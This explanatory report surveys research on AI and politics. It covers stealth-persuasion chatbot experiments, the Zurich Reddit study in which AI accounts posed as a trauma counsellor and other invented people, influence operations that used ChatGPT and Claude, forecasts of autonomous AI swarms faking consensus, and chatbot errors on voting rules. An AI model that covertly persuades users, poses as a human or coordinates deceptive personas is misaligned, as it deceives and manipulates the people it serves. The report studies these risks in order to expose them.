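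More mentions did not clearly persuade people more. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most openings. The third with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group was no more persuaded. Because the groups differed by only about one passing remark, this result is a poor guide to what would happen after fifty remarks.

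### Whether users would leave

People in the stealth group thought the chatbot was slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by just over 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages.

Velez and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial reason not to push harder. Doing so would have more effect on opinion, but it would also be easier to catch, and customers could go elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin. The differences are barely statistically significant, and they describe what participants said they would do. We can learn little from their actual behavior, because the researchers paid them $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations. The consent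 form also warned them that they might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users may be less alert.

### Reach multiplied by persuasiveness

Most persuasion experiments guarantee that everyone in the treatment group gets the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that this skips half the problem. They borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, for whom persuasion requires people to receive a message and then to accept it. Put as a formula:

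effect on a population = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Suppose a million people are voting on the congestion charge, and No is ahead by 3,000 votes. The campaign's disguised guide persuades 10 in every 100 people who talk to it to switch from No to Yes, but only 5,000 people open the link. So 500 people switch, the gap narrows by 1,000 votes, and the charge still fails. Now suppose instead that a popular assistant leans slightly towards Yes. It persuades only 1 in every 100 people to switch, but it discusses the charge with 200,000 people. Two thousand switch, the gap moves by 4,000 votes, and Yes wins, even though a survey experiment would have found the guide ten times as persuasive.

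Campaigns and AI companies face different obstacles to shifting political views with chatbots. A campaign can have its chatbot argue at any length, but it has to find people willing to listen. A company already has the audience but has to wait for the subject to come up. The basic income experiment concerns the company's obstacle, while Chen and colleagues set out to estimate what it would cost a campaign to overcome its own.

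The researchers tried three ways of getting Americans to talk to a political chatbot. Advertisements on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations for about $200, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per conversation to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers, lowered it to $2.39. In the researchers' own survey experiment, a chatbot conversation about college tuition for immigrants still had an effect of about 5 percentage points five weeks later. At that rate, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one vote, which would cost $48 to $74. The researchers estimate that a vote gained through video advertising costs $100. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version, published in 2026, gives almost the same figures.

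The comparison with advertising relies on a very cautious assumption that a video keeps only 1% of its effect outside an experiment. The video in the survey experiment had the same 5-point effect as the chatbot, but participants had to watch it and knew to pay attention. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At $50 per thousand views, 1% gives their figure of $100 a vote, while 14% would give about $7. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, even though the people who came through Meta's advertisements seemed less willing to engage with it than the survey participants were.

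On the median expert's view, then, advertising was much cheaper. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer chatbots outperformed advertisements in survey experiments, but a two-to-one advantage would not make up for the difference in cost. Campaigns also have difficulty getting many people to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, fewer than 1% sent the chatbot more than one message.

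### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's analyses of conversations with its chatbot Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations from the last full week of September, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day.

| Share of US Claude.ai conversations | 21–27 September 2026 | Election Day |
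|---|---|---|
| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | over 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% | not given |

The 0.01% amounts to about 25 conversations in the whole sample and is the upper end of Anthropic's range, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). On the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so a company with a view on abortion would have had far fewer opportunities to influence users than the researchers had with basic income.

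Surveys produce larger numbers because they count people rather than conversations. In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The two kinds of figure are compatible because someone who asks about an election in one of her 200 chatbot conversations in a year has devoted only 0.5% of them to elections, but still counts as a person the chatbot reached. The share of people is the relevant figure for the formula above.

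Most of these people want information. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used Anthropic's data for April and May, found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. It also found that primaries raised the political share of conversations by about 20% in the states that held them in May. But some voters want a recommendation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people who used chatbots to research their ballots and even choose a candidate. Anthropic's Election Day analysis found that such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests.

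That finding complicates one of Velez and colleagues' reassurances. They argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change. This may be true of people who want to argue about the president, but someone who asks how to vote in a county judge race probably has no view of the candidates, which should make her easier to persuade. Because she has asked for help, the chatbot also wouldn't need to wait for a chance to bring up politics or keep to two sentences. She may ask a day before she votes, leaving little time for the effect to fade. No experiment has yet measured how much a slanted answer would sway such a voter.

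### How far the basic income result generalises

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few people have settled views on basic income, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have backed similar ideas, so party loyalty gave people little reason to resist. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Payment also kept people talking to the chatbot, and the economics stories steered them towards relevant subjects.

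Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. A company could tell its chatbot to argue at greater length, or train it to persuade instead of relying on written instructions. It could also have the chatbot draw on slanted sources, which would influence its answers to questions that users raise on their own. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, while some people have used theirs for years. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey because the first effect was so small, so it is unclear whether even that effect lasted.

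The results support well the researchers' narrower conclusion that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and unnoticed just by changing its chatbot's instructions. They don't establish the broader claim that a company would need overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect, because the study tested only one restrained set of instructions. The researchers also point out that stealth persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside audits could detect it.

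Small effects can also decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If a third of the million voters in the congestion charge example used the same slanted assistant, and it raised support among them by one percentage point, Yes would gain about 3,300 votes. That estimate is probably high, because the experimental chatbot always argued against the user's existing view. If a company pushed everyone the same way, many of its users would already agree.

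### Writing assistants with slanted suggestions

When a writing assistant suggests how to finish a sentence, the user has already chosen the subject, so the assistant doesn't have to steer the conversation. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group had an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, another had one whose suggestions were critical of it, and a control group wrote unaided. People tended to express the assistant's view in their posts, and their own answers to a survey afterwards also leaned towards it.

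In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects that included the death penalty. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. The assistant also influenced people more than a static text with similar content did, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the effect. People may come to believe what they have just written and take the words for their own.

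In these experiments the researchers told people what to write about, a weakness that the basic income study was designed to avoid. Most of what people write with an assistant's help is presumably email and paperwork, no more political than their chatbot conversations. When they do write about politics, though, the assistant's slant can spread further than it would in a chatbot conversation, because other people read the result and attribute it to a human author.

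### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them, which the forum's rules prohibit. Neither the forum's members nor its moderators knew about the experiment until it was over.

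Members of the forum award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. This is weak evidence about everyday persuasion, because people on this forum have asked to hear the other side, and a delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind. The AI also invented personal histories, posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Nobody can tell how many of the deltas were due to these invented histories rather than its arguments.

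When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they objected that nobody had consented to take part, and that people come to the forum to talk to other people. They were particularly angry about the invented identities, and that another AI model had inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts to help tailor the comments. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally, and the company threatened legal action.

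The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended running the study. They said that the subject was important enough to justify it, that telling people in advance would have made a realistic test impossible, and that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. Before the study began, the university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

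The argument from realism has some force, since Velez and colleagues list as a limitation that their own participants knew they were in a study and may have been on guard. Checking comments for harmful content is a weaker defence, because it addresses only the harm that might follow from the persuasion. If a fake trauma counsellor changes someone's mind, the deception has already caused what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, even if the comment was polite.

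The basic income experiment also suggests that researchers can keep most of the realism without deceiving people who never agreed to take part. Its participants consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, but they did not know the topic, which side it would favor, or when it would appear. Such consent is harder to arrange on a public forum, because every reader of a thread would have to agree. With the moderators' help, researchers could still have built a separate forum for volunteers, though the group would have been smaller and more suspicious.

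## How do influence operations and campaigns use AI?

An *influence operation* is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Governments, political operators and marketing firms run them. In the cases that AI companies exposed in 2026, the operators mostly used AI for routine work, such as writing comments, polishing articles and drafting reports to their superiors. Most of these operations reached few real people. Those that reached more relied on radio stations, news editors, and local staff who didn't know who they were working for.

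### Grading how far an operation spreads

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without catching on.
3. It catches on in several communities across several platforms.
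4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale grades content by the kinds of places it reaches, not by how many people saw it or what they believed afterwards. A fake post about the congestion charge would be in Category Five if a councillor repeated it, even if only 40 people had read it. A fake video that half the city watched on one app might be only in Category Two. The categories are still useful because outsiders can usually check which one applies but can rarely see how many people viewed a post.

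### What AI did and what people did

The table shows six operations that the two companies exposed in 2026.

| Operation | Exposed by | AI's part | Work done by other means | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked posts on US tariffs and technology | OpenAI | Short comments, cartoons, work reports | Running fake accounts on X | 1 |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | Anthropic | Writing and rewriting articles | Setting up about 70 sites and their accounts | 2 |
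| Russian-run "International Burke Institute" | OpenAI | Promotional posts, replies, logos | Building the website, copying academic articles | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists | OpenAI | Polishing articles, pitching to editors, writing comments | Getting articles into real outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Scripts, graphics, staff contracts | Broadcasting daily on FM radio | 4 |
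| Russian front organisation in Latin America | OpenAI | Mostly internal reports, plus some forgeries | Hiring local researchers, tricking schools | 5 |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned. The first group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. It was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI found no sign that the data centre posts had spread beyond the operation's own activity. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and most of its posts that OpenAI found drew little or no response.

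OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it needs data centres and because some accounts linked to the second group were spreading false claims about ChatGPT's security. This may have influenced its decision to publicise an operation with almost no audience. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had, so the case is not evidence that opposition to data centres comes from China.

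OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's website, but not to write the articles on it. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The site also claimed ties to at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but none of them had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

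The institute's posts got few views, though Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. AI was hardly essential to the operation, because the operators wanted to look like scholars and copying real scholarship achieved this better than using a chatbot would have.

### The operation that spread furthest

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers the Iranian journalists and the Russian front in Latin America. OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category Five, higher than any operation it had rated before.

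The front called itself the Social Research Center and claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It actually aimed mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and sometimes to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Local employees produced much of its research in good faith, apparently unaware that Russians were in charge, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

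The rating came from a stunt in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's professed supporters from entering the country. If Poland had imposed the ban, the operation would have reached Category Six.

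AI's part in the stunt is unclear. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and OpenAI knows about the stunt from those reports. They used it less often to create fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the operation's fakes had an effect. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

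### Why distribution matters more than writing

The Iranian operation comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same people used the same chatbot to write both articles and social media comments. They invented seven journalists, pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets, and got almost 100 published or republished, including by one outlet with nearly two million Facebook followers. The comments got few likes, views or replies.

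The articles' success was more modest than it sounds. Some appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and post without prior review. An outlet's followers don't all read every article, and Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Still, the articles had more reach than the comments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar pattern across 30 operations it has exposed since 2024. Those that placed material in real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

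Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an advertising agency in France that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, changing its political position to suit each client. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified got little response. The report also describes a single Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who had more success using a local radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had set up in 2017. The station broadcast the operation's stories every day, and local news outlets carried them too.

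More sophisticated AI content hasn't solved the problem of reaching an audience either. OpenAI (2025) found a Russian operation that combined several AI tools and had moved into short videos, but its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers. According to LAist, Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helps operators with volume and translation but not with getting their material in front of people credibly.

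The exception is when an operator needs good writing to reach an audience. An editor who would reject an article in clumsy English may accept a fluent one. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation like this would have struggled much more a few years ago. That seems right, though it is a judgement about what would have happened without AI. Operators also had other ways to obtain fluent text, as the Burke Institute's copied articles show.

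### A propaganda site before and after AI

Case reports can't easily show how much AI adds to an influence operation, because they don't compare the same operation before and after it started using AI. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets.

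After the change, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In the researchers' survey experiment, participants found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This was a before-and-after study of one site, so another change at the same time, such as extra staff or money, could explain part of the increase. The increase was also in the number of articles published, which does not show that the site reached more readers.

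Extra articles can help in another way, however, by making a fake newspaper look real. Late in 2023, DC Weekly published an invented story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts. A site full of ordinary-looking news makes a story like that look somewhat less suspicious, but this one reached a large audience because American politicians repeated it.

### The forecast of AI swarms

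All of these operations depended on people to choose the message and find an outlet for it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in 2026, predict that AI could take over much of that work. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories;
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
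- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need little human oversight;
- can operate across several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts tend to post the same text at the same time, which makes them easy to spot. Accounts in an AI swarm could each write differently, post at different times and spend months taking part in a community before raising a political subject. They could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best.

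The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. Suppose ten residents are discussing the congestion charge in a neighbourhood forum, four for it and six against. The campaign adds ten AI personas who all support it. A newcomer now sees 14 of 20 people in favour, so support appears to be 70% when it is 40% among the actual residents. None of the personas needs to say anything false about the charge. The newcomer is misled by assuming that they are separate people who each reached their own view, which is normally a sensible assumption.

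Faking a consensus is easier in a small group. In a forum with 1,000 residents, 400 of them in favour, ten extra personas would raise apparent support only from 40% to 40.6%. Human operators could already fake a consensus in one small forum, but AI would make doing so in thousands of them at once much cheaper. If this worked, it would also make distribution easier, because the swarm would build its own audience instead of needing an editor or a radio station.

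Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend particularly on whether platforms reward coordinated posting. They also expect some people to move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets. Besides false consensus, they warn of mass harassment, a loss of trust in online conversation, and large volumes of text intended to influence future chatbots.

### How much of a swarm exists

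Several of the parts already exist. Anthropic found operators who saved their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, as a crude form of memory. The French agency's network rewrote the same stories with opposite slants for different audiences and amplified them with comments from more than 250 fake accounts. In Malaysia, a commercial platform linked to a Turkish company managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and tracked the likes and views they generated. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit showed that AI comments can pass as human in a real community for months.

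None of these amounts to the predicted swarm. People chose the topics and targets in the documented operations, and some of the coordination was clumsy. The French network gave itself away partly by publishing almost identical articles on different sites within three minutes of each other, a pattern that a swarm is supposed to avoid. The Malaysian platform recorded engagement, which isn't the same as AI agents changing strategy on their own.

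*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, also finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use, though it describes their components as emerging. It distinguishes swarms from *coordinated synthetic personas*, which are fake accounts with distinct identities that people still largely direct. Most of the documented networks look more like these personas.

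The evidence on how a swarm would affect a group's beliefs comes mainly from simulations. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language models play a naming game. In each round, two models picked a name and did better if they picked the same one. Whole groups settled on a shared name without anyone directing them, and a small minority that stuck to a different name could then lead the rest to adopt it.

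This shows that AI agents can form and overturn conventions among themselves, which is relevant to whether a swarm could coordinate without a central controller. It is much weaker evidence about voters. The models in the game had no reason to prefer one name over another, and the aim was to match their partner. A resident who thinks £12 is too much to pay has a reason to keep her view, and she can also ask her neighbours in person. Even if a simulation gave its agents political opinions, its results would depend on the rule it used for how they change their minds, and that rule is what is in dispute. A convincing test would put real people in a forum, with their consent, and randomly vary how many of the other members were AI.

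### Fakes in the 2024 elections

Predictions about AI and elections were most alarming in early 2024, at the start of a year in which dozens of countries voted. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, partly because of the coming elections.

Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of people, appeared in the campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. American regulators later fined the political consultant who arranged it $6 million. Biden won the primary easily, but that doesn't show whether the call kept anyone from voting.

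The available records show less AI deception in elections than was predicted. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, collected by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, such as candidates' use of AI to translate speeches. They argued that most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, by editing a video or taking a photograph out of context. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections that year.

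Both sources probably miss some cases. *Wired* could collect only what somebody had noticed and reported, and fact-checkers see little of what people send in private messages. Meta also had an interest in reporting a reassuring figure. But an enormous wave of persuasive fakes should have left more evidence than this, so the strongest predictions for 2024 were wrong about volume. A count of fakes can't show whether a few well-timed ones mattered in a particular contest.

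### From 2025 to the US midterms

Later cases involve AI at more stages of a campaign. Anthropic reported that before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into articles for Russian media. They also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. One post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views on Telegram, though other pieces went to established outlets with much larger audiences. Sandu's party kept its majority, but this doesn't show that the propaganda had no effect, because the party might have won by more without it.

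The Malaysian platform combined its network of fake accounts with census and electoral data covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had caught on with real communities. Anthropic also stopped a pro-government operator in Kenya who was preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 election.

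In the United States, political parties openly released some AI content. In October 2025, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans released an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had said to a news outlet, but not on camera. The video carried a label and its source was public, so it wasn't an influence operation. It could still mislead, because viewers judge people by their face and tone as well as their words.

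Campaigns in the 2026 midterms also used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign used chatbots to text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support. Campaigns give the chatbots approved material and instructions on how to engage people. They can then use them to hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

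AI systems that text voters are the closest real-world counterpart to the persuasion experiments. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot and hardly anyone used it. Texting partly avoids this problem because voters don't have to look for the chatbot, but they still have to reply, and keep replying long enough to read an argument. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, but only a field experiment would show how many votes those conversations gain.

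If such a chatbot pretended to be a neighbour, it would manipulate voters in much the same way as the disguised guide to the congestion charge.

### What investigators can't see

AI companies can read an operation's drafts and internal reports, which a social media platform would never see. But Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot follow an operation once it goes live, and then relies on public sources and other companies. Each company also sees only its own users. Anthropic linked the radio operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence arm. OpenAI found signs that Politology was also connected to the front in Latin America, but did not firmly attribute that operation to it. The two companies may have been looking at different parts of one larger effort.

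Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can see operators who run open models on their own computers. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations, which it had described earlier in 2026, emphasises this approach. The published cases therefore overrepresent people who used American chatbots and got caught. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of operations succeed.

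The low reach of most known operations is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. Companies shut some down early, as Anthropic did with the French network, so we don't know how many people they would have reached. And the best-hidden operations may never appear in a report. Fact-checks and official denials help show that a false story has spread, but only when someone has recognised it as false.

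Operators' own records are a poor substitute, because operators have an incentive to exaggerate. The Russians in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. Anthropic couldn't verify the millions of views and likes that the Malaysian platform's dashboards showed for one official. The platform's business was producing artificial views, so even an accurate count wouldn't show how many people watched.

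Evidence that real people saw a campaign's posts doesn't show that their beliefs changed either. The best-known example is from 2016, before generative AI, when Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to target American voters. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The posts may have reached mostly people who already agreed with them. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could easily miss.

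## How reliable and even-handed are chatbots and AI search as sources of political information?

Chatbots get most questions about voting right, but in two large tests before the 2026 US midterms, 12% to 14% of their answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date. Models lean in different political directions. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations shifts its answers slightly towards the user's party, though ChatGPT almost never tells people whom to vote for. Chatbots are least reliable on subjects with few good sources, such as minor local races and obscure Russian fabrications. Propagandists and candidates have both noticed that one new web page can change chatbots' answers on those subjects.

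### How a chatbot produces an answer

When the resident asks a chatbot what the congestion charge will cost, the answer depends on the chatbot's training, the company's instructions, the web pages it finds and what it has stored about her. Any of these can introduce errors or slant.

The model first learns from a huge collection of text with a cutoff date. If most of that text is older than the council's decision, the model may have learned the £5 figure from the draft plan and never encountered the £12 one. It also absorbs whatever people publish in bulk, including propaganda, unless its developers filter the text first. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from the training data, which they believed nobody had done before. Post-training then shapes the kinds of answer the model tends to give, and can give it an unintended political lean.

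The company then adds standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, to every conversation. Users don't normally see these instructions, which might tell the model to give both sides of a political question or to avoid the question. Companies also decide which questions get an AI answer at all.

Most chatbots now search the web when someone asks about current events, and write the answer from the pages they find. This corrects the £5 error if the search finds the council's page, but repeats it if the search finds the draft plan. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) collected articles that AI systems had cited in answers about the midterms. The articles about one Senate candidate included one that attributed someone else's views on 9/11 to him.

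Some chatbots also draw on earlier conversations. If the resident has mentioned her son's asthma, the chatbot may emphasize air quality when she asks about the charge, even though nobody has told it to persuade her.

Many audits miss part of this process because researchers often query the model through its API, the interface programmers use, without the consumer product's system prompt or any memory of the user.

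### Wrong answers about voting

Questions about how to vote are good tests of accuracy because election offices publish the answers. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (a research group), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots 15 such questions for each of ten US states in June 2026. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% incomplete or unclear, and 12% wrong or outdated. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

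The researchers conclude that 12% of answers could seriously mislead a voter. That figure may be too low, because their definition of an incomplete answer includes omissions that could get a ballot rejected. But they chose states partly because the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers a much larger project, which had 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting procedures were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The two projects found similar error rates but differ in how many of the errors mattered.

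Both projects found large differences between products. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of de la Fuente and colleagues' English questions, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Gardner's sample, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten. Both projects also found that chatbots served Spanish speakers worse. In de la Fuente and colleagues' project, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. In Gardner's, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no response, compared with 14% of English ones.

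Other tests have found error rates from zero to over a third. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers in two rounds. For The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan requested a ballot guide for an address in every US county. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, and The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) mentions a test by the British think tank Demos.

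| Test | Subject | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| States United, late 2025 | Voting and candidates, six states | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | Voting and candidates, three states | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules, ten states | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Voting procedures | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Congressional district for an address | 22% of guides that named one |
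| Demos, in The New York Times | Scotland's election of May 2026 | More than a third |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Elections | Nearly 36% |

A system can make few errors and still give unhelpful answers. During States United's second round, Google began replacing many of its written election summaries with bare lists of links, which are unlikely to contain false statements. ChatGPT's error rate of zero is more impressive, but 89% of its lists of candidates for governor left out at least one declared candidate. In the Washington Post test, ChatGPT was among the chatbots that named the wrong congressional district least often, mainly because it seldom named one. Across all six chatbots, 48% of the guides gave no district and 22% of the rest gave the wrong one, or about 11% of all guides.

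Some of the errors came from other AI systems. ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong district, citing a voter-guide website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", corrected the page.

Chatbots do better when asked about a familiar falsehood. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about subjects such as voting machines and noncitizen voters. No chatbot endorsed the claims in more than 4% of its English answers, though Muse Spark hedged in 22% and Gemini in 18%. This matters because 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts, according to a poll that the newsletter Anchor Change conducted with the Rainey Center.

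### What AI search changes

Many people see AI answers without opening a chatbot, because Google puts AI-written summaries above its ordinary results. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same roughly 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025, and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%.

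The AI answers varied less in content than ordinary search results and linked less often to little-visited websites. They cited more sources with low credibility ratings and fewer with high ones. They also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. The credibility and political ratings all come from one database, Media Bias/Fact Check, so those findings depend on its judgements. With so many results, even tiny differences would be statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide to how much they matter.

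Less variety is fine for factual questions, such as what a congestion charge costs, because everyone should get the same answer. It is more of a problem when people ask whether the charge is a good idea, because a single summary may leave out the disagreement that a page of links would show.

The share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% in autumn 2024 to 66% in late August 2025. Aral and colleagues collected no results between those dates, so their data can't show when, how quickly or why Google made the change. They describe it as coming almost overnight and connect it with an order that President Trump signed in January 2025 against government efforts to police online speech, but Google could have had other reasons, such as more confidence in its technology. The finding does show that a company can quietly change what much of the world reads about a sensitive subject.

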